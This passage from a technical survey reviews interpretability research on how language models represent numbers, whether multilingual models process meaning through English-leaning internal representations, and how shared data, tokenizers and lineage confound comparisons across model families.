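| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Context cut to 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context cut to 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled by its overall frequency | chance |

The last row shows that frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks but contributes nothing to separability. The swap keeps realistic sequences of numbers but puts them among unrelated words, and most of the structure disappears, so the words around a number matter a great deal. Rounding is one plausible reason, since a writer who estimates a crowd is more likely to choose 350 than 347. The model scored 45.0 when it could see the surrounding words but never two numbers together, so numbers also provide information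 about one another.

The score can miss information that an embedding contains. The unmodified transformer scored 85.4 at period 10 but 63.5 at period 5, even though a number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5. A linear probe for period 5 has to group 3 and 8 together, which is difficult if their embeddings are far apart.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circular arrangement of months in model representations to similar statistics. How often two months appear together in text depends only on the interval between them, and the researchers prove that this symmetry produces a circle in word-embedding models. The circle persists even when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. Separately trained models could therefore acquire the same geometry from ordinary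 text, a problem that also affects other mechanisms.

### Architecture and optimizer

Fu and colleagues then kept the text fixed and varied the architecture and the optimizer, the procedure that updates a model's weights during training. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are modern recurrent architectures, and Muon and AdamW are optimizers.

| Design | Score with Muon | Score with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
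| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | no test | chance |

Separable structure does not require attention, and neither optimizer is better for every design. The LSTM fails, but the other two recurrent models succeed, so recurrence is not the cause. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference, but adding residual connections, which pass each layer's input on to the next layer, raised its score from chance to 39. Without them, the LSTM's number embeddings seem to have captured little beyond how common each number is.

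All these models had tied embeddings, meaning that the same vector represents a token in the input and sets its score as a prediction. Token frequency may affect embeddings more in tied models, so the results might differ somewhat for untied models such as Llama 3 8B.

### Learning from addition alone

Models can also learn the structure without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on sums, again with tokens of up to three digits. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and could span three tokens. For 123,456 + 700,800, the model has to produce "824" and then "256". The last token is the remainder of 456 + 800 after division by 1,000, and the first requires the same kind of calculation, plus a carry. Because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, these remainder problems favour waves with those periods. Training with either optimizer produced sharp peaks and nearly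 perfect scores.

This explanation is simplest when the number of digits is a multiple of three. If the tokenizer groups digits from the left, the last token of a seven-digit sum is a single digit. To predict that token, the model has to find the sum's remainder after division by 10, which should encourage the same periods.

In the other version, every number and sum was below 1,000 and fitted into one token. The model never had to discard a multiple of 1,000, so the task did not encourage it to learn remainders. The peaks varied with the optimizer and random seed, and the scores stayed near chance. With one seed, the model trained with AdamW still learned to solve sums it had not seen. This agrees with the earlier experiment in which GPT-2 XL learned addition from scratch without the fast waves.

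The two versions differ in the length of the sums as well as in tokenization, so Fu and colleagues also trained models on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. The usual peaks and scores appeared with tokens of up to three digits but not with tokens of up to six. This comparison is better but still imperfect, because a much larger vocabulary gives the model fewer examples of each token.

Changing the number base changed the periods. Models trained on six-digit sums in base 10 had perfect scores at periods 2, 5 and 10, and those trained in base 15 had perfect scores at 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the scores were at chance. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine the last digit in base 10, and the remainders for 3 and 5 do the same in base 15. Because 16 is a power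 of 2, finding the last digit in base 16 can't be split into independent smaller problems in this way. The explanation is plausible, but the base 16 result shows that remainder problems alone do not guarantee the structure.

The structure also seems to help with learning. During fine-tuning on addition, the model trained on unmodified text learned much faster than the one trained on text with resampled numbers. But resampling destroys everything a model could learn about numbers from the text, so separable groups may not explain the difference.

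### Larger pretrained models

Eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, all scored above 98 at periods 2, 5 and 10. Unlike the LSTM, they therefore share more than the peaks.

The results at period 3 are harder to attribute to round numbers. GPT-2 was at chance, but Llama 3 models scored 34.3, 73.7 and 99.8 as their size increased from 1 to 8 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 scored 98.8 at period 3 and 84.4 at period 7. A number's last digit doesn't help predict whether it is divisible by 3 or 7, so these models have learned some regularity beyond decimal digits.

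Fu and colleagues also probed the last token of numbers up to 999,999 in seven of these models, and the scores at period 1,000 ranged from 88 to 99. Llama's score is less impressive because the last token of a six-digit number consists of its last three digits, which already determine the remainder. At period 7, where the remainder depends on all the digits, all seven models were near chance.

### Digit-level tokenizers

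*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) compares tokenizers more directly, using Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each digit of a number, Levy and Geva trained a linear probe to map the activation at the last token to one of ten points on a circle. On numbers held out of training, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, on average from layer 3 onwards. In most other bases, accuracy did not exceed 20%. Reading the whole number as a single point on one large circle gave the right number less than 1% of the time.

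Their circle for the last digit corresponds to the helix's period-10 circle. The numbers 62 and 69 have the same position on the tens-digit circle but different positions on the helix's period-100 circle.

Llama's errors are consistent with representing numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. Levy and Geva also reversed the activation along one digit's circle, which should change that digit by 5, turning 375 into 325 if applied to the tens digit. This gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. The digit representations evidently affect the output, but Llama may also store the number in other ways. The probes, trained only on numerals, also worked to some extent on numbers written as words.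 At the best layer, they correctly identified 68.6% of the words from "zero" to "fifty".

The agreement between Llama and Mistral is weaker evidence for a shared representation than the accuracies suggest. Llama reads 375 as a single token, so it must have learned that the number contains a 7. Mistral reads the 7 as a separate token and only has to pass it on to the last position. A linear probe can also place ten distinct vectors on a circle even if the model does not arrange them that way. The intervention could help settle this, but Levy and Geva ran it only in Llama.

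During addition, models that produce numbers one digit at a time work differently from models that produce several digits as one token. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), probes read all three digits of the answer from Llama 3 just before it produced the answer as one token. Gemma and Mistral produce the hundreds digit first. Just before they did so, probes read that digit well and the tens digit less well, and were right about the units digit less than 24% of the time.

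Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for the MLP neurons that handle each digit. They gave Llama 3 8B the sum 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activations of its neurons for the units digit with those from 261 + 512 = 773. This should change only the last digit, giving 573. Such replacements succeeded in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In OLMo 2 7B, which has the same kind of number tokens, the figures were 44%, 54% and 51.5%.

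Baeumel and colleagues conclude that these circuits exist regardless of a model's tokenizer, but their results for Gemma 2 9B give this only limited support. As Gemma prepares the first digit of the answer, it has a large group of hundreds neurons, a short-lived group of tens neurons and no units neurons. The hundreds group contains 70% to 90% of the neurons in each layer, so replacing it changes most of the layer, and the researchers call that test somewhat trivial. They note that models with different tokenizers learn different tasks, because Gemma can leave the later digits for later steps.

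The geometry may differ as well. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found the digits spread along a curve with 0 and 9 far apart, whereas on a circle they would be neighbors. The model's mistakes were usually off by one, without jumps between 0 and 9. However, last-layer activations are close to the output vectors of the digit tokens, so the curve may reflect how Qwen chooses its next token more than how it represents numbers in earlier layers.

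Cacioli compared Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 on the same numbers in ordinary sentences. In all five, two numbers' activations were farther apart than the numbers' sizes would predict if one had more digits than the other. Adding a jump at 100 to the size-based prediction improved its correlation with the actual distances by 0.162 to 0.476. The reported improvement around 150 was at most 0.042 in the four families other than Phi. Four of the five tokenizers use an extra token from 100 onwards, which could explain the jump, but Llama 3's does not. The correlation for Llama still improved by 0.319, more than for Mistral, Gemma or Qwen. Since Llama receives 99 and 100 as one arbitrary token each, it must have learned the boundary from how people use these numbers in text.

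## English as an internal language in multilingual models

About 90% of Llama 2's training text is English and only 0.13% is Chinese, but the model can still complete Chinese sentences. It might do so by working in English internally and switching to Chinese at the end. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of this, and later studies did the same in models with very different training data.

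### Three phases in Llama 2

Wendler and colleagues needed prompts with one obvious next word that clearly belongs to one language. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the translation. The correct next token is 花 ("flower"). In other prompts, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. Each Chinese answer and its English translation were single tokens in Llama 2, so the researchers could apply the logit lens at the last position and read off the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at each layer.

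The 80-layer Llama 2 70B processed the translation prompts in three phases. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary, and it would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

| Layers | Entropy | Probability of the English word | Probability of the Chinese word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | near zero | near zero |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | rises sharply, then declines | grows slowly |
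| 71–80 | low | falls below the Chinese word | overtakes the English word and jumps in the last five layers |

The study plots these probabilities as curves without giving exact figures, but the entropy sets a lower limit on the probability of the most likely token. If the entropy is H bits, that probability is at least 2^(−H), which is 25% to 50% in the middle phase. If probability were spread evenly across all tokens, each would get 0.003%. The most likely token is not always the exact English word that the researchers counted, since it could be a synonym.

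The two smaller Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B followed the same pattern, which also held for German, French and Russian. The one exception was the repetition of Chinese words, where the probability of the Chinese word rose as early as that of the English one.

### English words or English-leaning concepts

These results can be interpreted in two ways. The vector in layer 50 may represent the English word "flower", which the last layers translate. Or it may represent the concept of a flower, which the output vector for "flower" may fit better than the one for 花 because the model learned mostly from English. The logit lens can't distinguish between these interpretations, since it shows only which output vectors best match the vector in that layer.

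Wendler and colleagues therefore measured how much of the residual stream lines up with output vectors at all. If h is the residual stream and u_t the output vector of token t, their measure, token energy, is the square root of

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens).

A typical output vector would score about 100%. In Llama 2 70B, the residual stream stayed near 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%. So most of the vector has little to do with the next token, even when the lens assigns a high probability to an English word. Wendler and colleagues conclude that the model works with concepts, and that these concepts are biased towards English.

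The low energy is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the energy is only 30% even at the end, when the model is about to produce a Chinese word. A vector could contain an English word and still have an energy of 20% if the rest of it held context and instructions.

### Patching the language and the concept separately

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate "book" from German to Italian and the other to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied at any layer up to 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese. Copying at layers 12 to about 16 changed the answer to "lemon" in Italian, and copying at later layers changed it to "book" in Italian.

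The output language therefore reaches the last position before the concept does. The middle stage was less distinct in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen1.5-7B, where the two steps seem to overlap more. The order may also depend on the task, because Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in factual recall.

A second experiment tested whether a concept has the same representation in every language. Suppose the vector for a word is the sum of a concept part and a language part. Averaging the vectors for "book" from k languages would then give

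z_book + (1/k)(z_language 1 + … + z_language k),

which leaves the concept intact. If the two parts were inseparable, the average would be a muddle. Dumas and colleagues averaged "book" over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, then inserted the result at the position of the word to be translated. Llama 2 7B gave the Chinese word for "book" with a higher probability than when it received the vector from a single language. Averaging over different example words in one language pair brought no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages.

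The same improvement appeared in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen1.5-7B and Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model from Cohere. This is one of the broader replications in the field, although it covers only simple, picturable nouns. It is also strong evidence against a separate translation routine for every pair of languages. But it doesn't show which of the two readings is right, because the average would work just as well if the model turned every word for "book" into the English word.

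### The semantic hub account

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that a model maps inputs with the same meaning to nearby vectors in its middle layers, whatever their language. They separately claim that this shared space can be interpreted using the output vectors of the model's dominant language.

They tested the first claim on 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In Llama 2, Llama 3, the Chinese model Baichuan 2 and the multilingual BLOOM, the residual streams of a sentence and its translation were more similar than those of unrelated sentences, especially in the middle layers. This test doesn't depend on output vectors, so it supports a shared space of concepts more directly than the logit lens can.

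The test of the second claim gave Llama 3 8B the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens favoured the English translation of the next token over the Chinese token itself. The effect therefore doesn't require translation prompts or a list of examples.

The pattern extends to inputs other than language, such as arithmetic. When Llama 3 had to complete a sum, the lens gave the numeral and the English number word similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable. Wu and colleagues also report that interventions made with English text predictably change the model's output for other kinds of input, so the model evidently uses the English-like vectors and they are not just a leftover of training.

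### Llama, Gemma, Mixtral and Aya

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences instead of single words, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They prompted each of four models to write 720 sentences. For every word, GPT-4o judged whether the tokens decoded by the lens included an English translation or close synonym. For instance, when Llama 3.1 70B continued a French story about a boat on a lake, the lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote the French words.

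| Model | Main training languages | Mandarin words with an English equivalent in the lens | Mandarin test words that are one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 | 71% | 50 of 64 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% | 0 of 64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% | 35 of 64 |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% | 47 of 64 |

The models trained on more languages showed less English. Tokenization can't explain this order, because Gemma has the most single-token Mandarin words and also the highest share of English. Schut and colleagues were less sure why Mixtral showed more English than Llama in French (63% compared with 57%) and German (71% compared with 58%), since both models were trained heavily on those languages. They suggest that smaller models rely on English more. Aya doesn't fit that idea well, because it has half as many parameters as Llama and showed the least English.

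Nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than function words did, at least in Llama and Aya. Part of this gap may come from how GPT-4o matched words to their English equivalents, because a word like the French "du" has no single equivalent. The count covers only English, so it doesn't show how often a French word appears while a model is writing German.

Schut and colleagues then tried to steer the models. To make a sentence mention love, for example, they subtracted the residual stream for "hate" from the one for "love" and added a multiple of this topic vector while the model was writing. A second vector set the output language. Topic vectors made from English sentences worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. They argue that if the models' representation space were truly universal, vectors from every language would work equally well.

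The steering result is good evidence that English has a privileged role, but the cause of the result is less clear. The models saw far more English, so their English vectors may be less noisy. English words also take fewer tokens on average in all four tokenizers. Topic vectors from different languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they mostly point the same way. According to Schut and colleagues, the semantic hub study found that English vectors were only about as effective as target-language vectors, or slightly more effective.

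Their interpolation experiment fits a shared concept better than a private English vocabulary. They took the residual streams for "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation and mixed them:

α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English).

When the city's name was accepted in either language, accuracy stayed roughly between the accuracies for the two languages as the mixing weight α changed. So mixing preserved the fact and changed only the language of the answer. All four models were most likely to answer in English. This preference is consistent with an internal space that leans towards English, but it could also arise in the last layers, since models sometimes slip into English in ordinary use.

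### Models trained on more Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic

If the training mixture causes the English phase, changing the mixture should change the internal language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 13B with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 after further training on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. On Japanese prompts, the lens showed English in the middle layers of Llama 2, both languages in Swallow, and almost only Japanese in LLM-jp when the prompt contained no other language.

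The group's 2025 paper, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues), added Chinese, French and Arabic, with one adapted and one balanced model for each language. Some of the results on gap-filling prompts in each model's own language are below.

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English | English |
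| Swallow | Llama 2, then 90% Japanese and 10% English | Japanese and English |
| LLM-jp-3 | 45.8% English, 48.6% Japanese | mainly Japanese |
| Baichuan 2 | mainly English and Chinese, shares undisclosed | mainly Chinese |
| Lucie | 33.3% English, 32.1% French | mainly French, sometimes English |
| Jais | 59.0% English, 29.4% Arabic | mainly Arabic |

The internal language broadly follows the training mixture, but not in proportion to it. Jais was trained on twice as much English as Arabic, yet showed mainly Arabic on Arabic prompts. Swallow's training data, including the data used to train Llama 2, was about 86% English and 4% Japanese, yet Japanese was clearly visible internally. Late training apparently has more influence than its share of the data would suggest. One exception is Claire-Mistral, a Mistral model further trained only on French, which showed little French in its middle layers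 when translating.

The source and target languages in the prompt also affect which internal language appears. When LLM-jp-3 translated the French word "préparation" into Chinese, the lens showed the Japanese word 準備 before the Chinese 准备. Earlier layers of the Japanese models generally favoured whichever of their two main languages was closer to the source language, and later layers favoured the one closer to the target, with English being closer to French and Japanese closer to Chinese. The 2024 preprint found one exception in Swallow, which showed more Japanese when translating from Chinese to French than from French to Chinese.

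The clearest reversal is in Baichuan 2, where Chinese dominated the earlier middle layers even when the model processed English Wikipedia sentences, and English took over only at the end. Wu and colleagues measured this by estimating which language each token in the vocabulary belongs to, then using the lens to calculate the total probability of each language at each layer. Language models therefore don't all go through an English phase, but they generally seem to have a middle phase that leans towards a language the model handles well.

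BLOOM, which was trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, showed no clear internal language. When the lens was applied to its middle layers, the most likely tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. The lens works badly in BLOOM for other purposes too, so this could be a failure of the method. BLOOM does represent translations of the same text similarly, which suggests that its languages share a representation space.

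Some evidence suggests that a model's internal language affects its answers. Zhong and colleagues asked models in Japanese for the official language of "our country". Llama 2 answered "English", while Swallow and LLM-jp-3 settled on "Japanese" well before the final layers. But the test had only 49 questions, and the Japanese models had also learned more about Japan, which could explain their answers without any difference in internal language. When similar questions were asked in English, all three models tended to give American answers.

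These models also differ in tokenizer, size of training set and developer, so only controlled bilingual pretraining could isolate the effect of the mixture.

### Qwen

Alibaba hasn't published the exact training mixture of its Qwen models, and the findings about them conflict. *Getting More from Less* (2024) applied the logit lens to Qwen1.5 and found no English in the middle layers, whereas Mistral 7B produced English before the target language. On this evidence, Wendler and colleagues' result doesn't hold for Qwen1.5, but Dumas and colleagues' result does. A model can evidently share concepts across languages without an English phase that the logit lens can detect.

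Work on newer Qwen models has concentrated on chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models including R1-Qwen-32B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. Predictions developed through the layers in much the same way in every language, and residual streams for widely used languages were closer to those for English. They take this as a sign of an English-centred path. However, they measured similarity only to English. If all widely used languages share a space, each will be close to Chinese as well as to English. A comparison with Chinese as the reference would show whether English is at the centre.

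Qwen3-8B also keeps languages apart to some extent. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had the model reason in English and 14 other languages. Each language occupied its own region in every layer examined, including the middle ones. Chinese, French, Spanish and German were consistently nearer to English than languages such as Hebrew and Bulgarian were. This separation is compatible with shared concepts if every vector also contains a part that represents the language, as in the averaging experiment.

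A model's performance gives only indirect evidence of its internal language, because a model can write its reasoning in Chinese while its middle layers lean towards English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B solve school maths problems at least about as well when they reason in Chinese as when they reason in English. ELYZA-Shortcut-1.0-Qwen-32B, a Japanese company's adaptation of Qwen, averaged 69.8% in Chinese and 63.6% in English. The paper attributes such results to the amount of Chinese in the training data. In *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise cite strong results in other languages as evidence against the common assumption that models work in English.

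The style of Qwen's Chinese is a further complication. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) compares models' descriptions of Wikipedia topics with human writing and gives more natural text a lower score.

| Measure | Human reference | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese vocabulary | 25.91 | 37.08 | 33.29 |
| Chinese sentence structure | 2.93 | 20.66 | 10.32 |
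| English vocabulary | 23.07 | 25.31 | 26.79 |
| English sentence structure | 3.53 | 13.67 | 16.80 |

Qwen2's output is closer to human English than Llama's but further from human Chinese, even though Qwen2's developer is Chinese and Llama's is American. Both models are instruction-tuned, and training on translated text can make their Chinese less natural. The naturalness of a model's output is therefore a poor guide to its internal language.

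### What the logit lens can and can't show

The Japanese studies scored each word by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, which puts words that the tokenizer splits at a disadvantage. A word of three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each scores only 0.22, while a single English token with the same probability scores 0.6. Wendler and colleagues instead counted every token that could begin the right word. This can overstate the word's probability, because the tokenizer splits some Chinese characters into bytes. The first byte of 准, for example, also begins about 4,000 other characters, so a high probability for it is weak evidence of which word the model will produce.

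Wendler and colleagues suspected that a lack of single-token words also causes a model to pass through English. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and Chinese showed the weakest English phase on the repetition task. Their Estonian results don't fit this explanation well, because only one of 99 Estonian words was a single token in Llama 2, yet Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers when the model repeated words.

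Related languages cause a different problem because their words can begin with the same token. The French "photographier" and the English "photograph" can both begin with "photo", so the lens can't show which language the token belongs to. Wendler and colleagues removed such pairs. Zhong and colleagues think remaining overlaps may explain why Lucie sometimes appeared to favour English. *Getting More from Less* reports the same kind of error.

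Adding up probabilities over the whole vocabulary, as in the Baichuan 2 test, avoids having to choose particular words. But when the lens spreads probability almost evenly across tokens, the language with the most tokens in the vocabulary scores highest. This biases the measure toward English in Llama 2, so only layers with a clear prediction are informative.

The lens also misses any part of the residual stream at right angles to all the output vectors, because that part adds nothing to any token's score. Later layers can still use it, for instance to keep track of the target language. In Llama 2 the output vectors do span the whole space, but very unevenly, with a quarter of the directions accounting for half of their variation. Information along the weaker directions barely affects the lens's output.

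A more accurate lens would not necessarily help. The tuned lens adds a trained correction at each layer so that its readings match the model's final prediction. On these prompts that prediction is Chinese, so the training would make the lens read an English-like vector as Chinese, hiding the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

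## Shared training data, tokenizers and lineage as alternative explanations

Finding the same mechanism in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama is weaker evidence that it is general than finding it in three unrelated models would be. Developers train on much of the same text, borrow each other's tokenizers and designs, and sometimes train new models on the output of older ones.

### What the families have in common

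The clearest case is GPT-J and Pythia, both of which EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 mostly English datasets. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report in *Pythia* that the Pythia models also take their tokenizer from GPT-NeoX, and their parallel layers and method of setting the starting weights from GPT-J. So two of the three models in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the number helix had learned from the same text and had nearly the same design.

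The third, Llama 3.1, belongs to a line whose first models were trained on similar sources. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) reports that those first models were trained mostly on data already used for other language models. About 82% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, either directly or through a cleaned-up version called C4. The rest came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, Stack Exchange and code on GitHub. One of the two book collections was taken from the Pile.

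Two models can share a source without sharing many documents. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that the Pile's Common Crawl portion consists of 22 random chunks out of 3,679, so the Pile probably lacks most of the web pages that LLaMA was trained on. The overlap must be much greater for Wikipedia, which is in both the Pile and LLaMA's training data.

Other developers then adopted LLaMA's choice of sources. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an attempt to recreate LLaMA's training corpus, and *Beyond Scale* (2023) describes SlimPajama, another public dataset, as a reproduction of the same corpus with duplicates removed.

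Tokenizers spread in the same way. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) found that Llama 3's tokenizer is GPT-3.5's list of 100,000 merges (rules for joining pieces of text) with 27,744 added. *Beyond Text Compression* (2025) suggests that developers borrow tokenizers because designing and testing a new one is expensive. Llama 3 probably inherited its way of splitting numbers from OpenAI along with the list.

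Developers also train some models on other models' outputs or predicted probabilities, which is called distillation. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes that Meta made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 and then distilling, and that Google trained Gemma 2 2B and 9B on a larger model's predictions. Links between companies are harder to document. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) calls model lineages "already heavily entangled" and reports evidence of possible links involving Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

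Researchers can trace some of this ancestry by comparing models' weights. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare two models' weights after removing the structure that training produces in any such network. In their benchmarks, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and compressed descendants from independent models. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, used the weights of over 110 pairs of models to distinguish pairs of independent origin from pairs that share a series or base model. But Thakur and Khoury's test classifies distilled models as unrelated, so a model's weights can look independent even though it was trained on another model's outputs. Detecting distillation requires examining outputs, as *PhyloLM* (2024) does when it draws family trees of models from the tokens they generate.

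### How many independent observations nine models are worth

If n measurements have equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. For independent measurements it would be σ²/n. The correlated measurements are therefore worth

n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested entity binding in nine models. Nobody has measured how correlated models are in their mechanisms, but suppose the correlation between any two of these is 0.8. The nine models then count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, because at this correlation the count can never exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25.

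The nine models come from three families, in groups of three, four and two, so some are more closely related than others. If the correlation is 0.8 within a family and 0.3 between families (again assumed), the nine count as about 2.0 independent models. Nine models from nine families, with a correlation of 0.3 throughout, would count as 2.6. Testing a new family therefore adds more evidence than testing another size of the same one.

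*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.679 between the errors of ten forecasting agents that ran on the same model, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

These last figures measure forecasting errors, so they do not support the assumed 0.8. A forecasting error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, whether or not they learned from the same text.

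*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how dependent models appear to be on one another varies with the chosen baseline. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that every model gets them right and the other half are coin tosses, the expected figure is 75%, even though the models are still independent on each question. The same problem applies to mechanisms. If every competent model needs something like an induction head, finding such heads in nine families is not evidence that the families copied each other.

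### Four causes of agreement

Two models may share a mechanism because the task permits few solutions, their architecture favours a particular solution, the training text contains the pattern, or one model descends from the other. Retraining a model with one factor changed should give different results depending on which explanation is correct.

| Cause | New architecture, same text | Same architecture, different text | New random starting weights |
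|---|---|---|---|
| Few solutions | recurs | recurs if the text still requires the task | recurs |
| Architecture | changes | recurs | recurs |
| Pattern in the data | recurs | changes | recurs |
| Descent | disappears | disappears | disappears |

The last row applies to inherited weights. Retrieval-head scores matched closely between base models and their derivatives but not between families, as expected if the similarity comes from shared descent. A distilled model starts from new weights, so any resemblance to its teacher would have to come through the teacher's output, which makes distillation more like shared data.

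Several causes can operate at once, as with number embeddings, where either ordinary text or long sums could produce the same structure.

### Experiments on lineage and data

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* found that small models share a geometry in how they represent true and false statements from different categories. Its researchers preregistered the hypothesis that shared lineage explains this, then tested it by adding OLMo-2-1B and TinyLlama-1.1B, which were trained without a teacher model. TinyLlama ranked fifth and OLMo seventh of fourteen models, ahead of Gemma 2 2B and both Llama models, so the hypothesis failed. This is evidence against a shared teacher as the cause, but it doesn't rule out shared data, because TinyLlama was trained on SlimPajama, a reproduction of LLaMA's corpus.

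In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image and text models on datasets that shared between none and all of their examples. The models' representations generally became more similar as the overlap increased. In a separate experiment, they trained two image classifiers on the same pictures to label different properties, such as shape or colour. The classifiers' representations were more similar when they had more labels in common.

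Overlap in data and task together predicted similarity best, with a mutual information of 0.747, compared with 0.566 for task alone and 0.360 for data alone. The comparison isn't fair, because the task-only figure comes from one kind of image classifier and the others from several kinds of model. The experiment also probably understates what shared data contributes, because even two halves of a dataset with no overlap, such as different pages of Shakespeare, come from the same source.

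The best-controlled evidence on language data comes from Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 models with 310 million parameters and the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe, some on English alone and others on English and one of eight other languages. For each pair of models, they used 3,000 common words to rotate one model's representations to align with the other's. They then measured where 1,000 other English concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as whether "wedding dress" lay closer to red or to white.

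In all 32 comparisons, English concepts differed more between a bilingual and an English-only model than between English-only models with different random seeds. This remained true when the two models were trained on the same amount of English from entirely different documents. The second language therefore affected how the bilingual models represented English, although each concept's nearest neighbours changed very little.

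This evidence is limited because each bilingual condition had only one seed and some of the uncertainty intervals were wide. A bilingual model must also get either more total training or less English than its counterpart, so no single comparison controls for both. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test whether the shifts affect what the models write.

### Untrained models and the Platonic representation hypothesis

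In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on the same statistical model of reality. If this is true, model families would have similar representations because they are all learning about the same world, and shared datasets would explain less of the similarity.

Much of the evidence uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. If X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted,

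CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 1 means that the arrangements match apart from rotation and overall scale.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, computed CKA for 14 models from 8 families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average similarity of 0.612, while versions with random weights scored 0.864. The untrained models also shared more nearest neighbours (0.592 compared with 0.435). They conclude that the transformer design makes models similar before training and that training makes them less similar.

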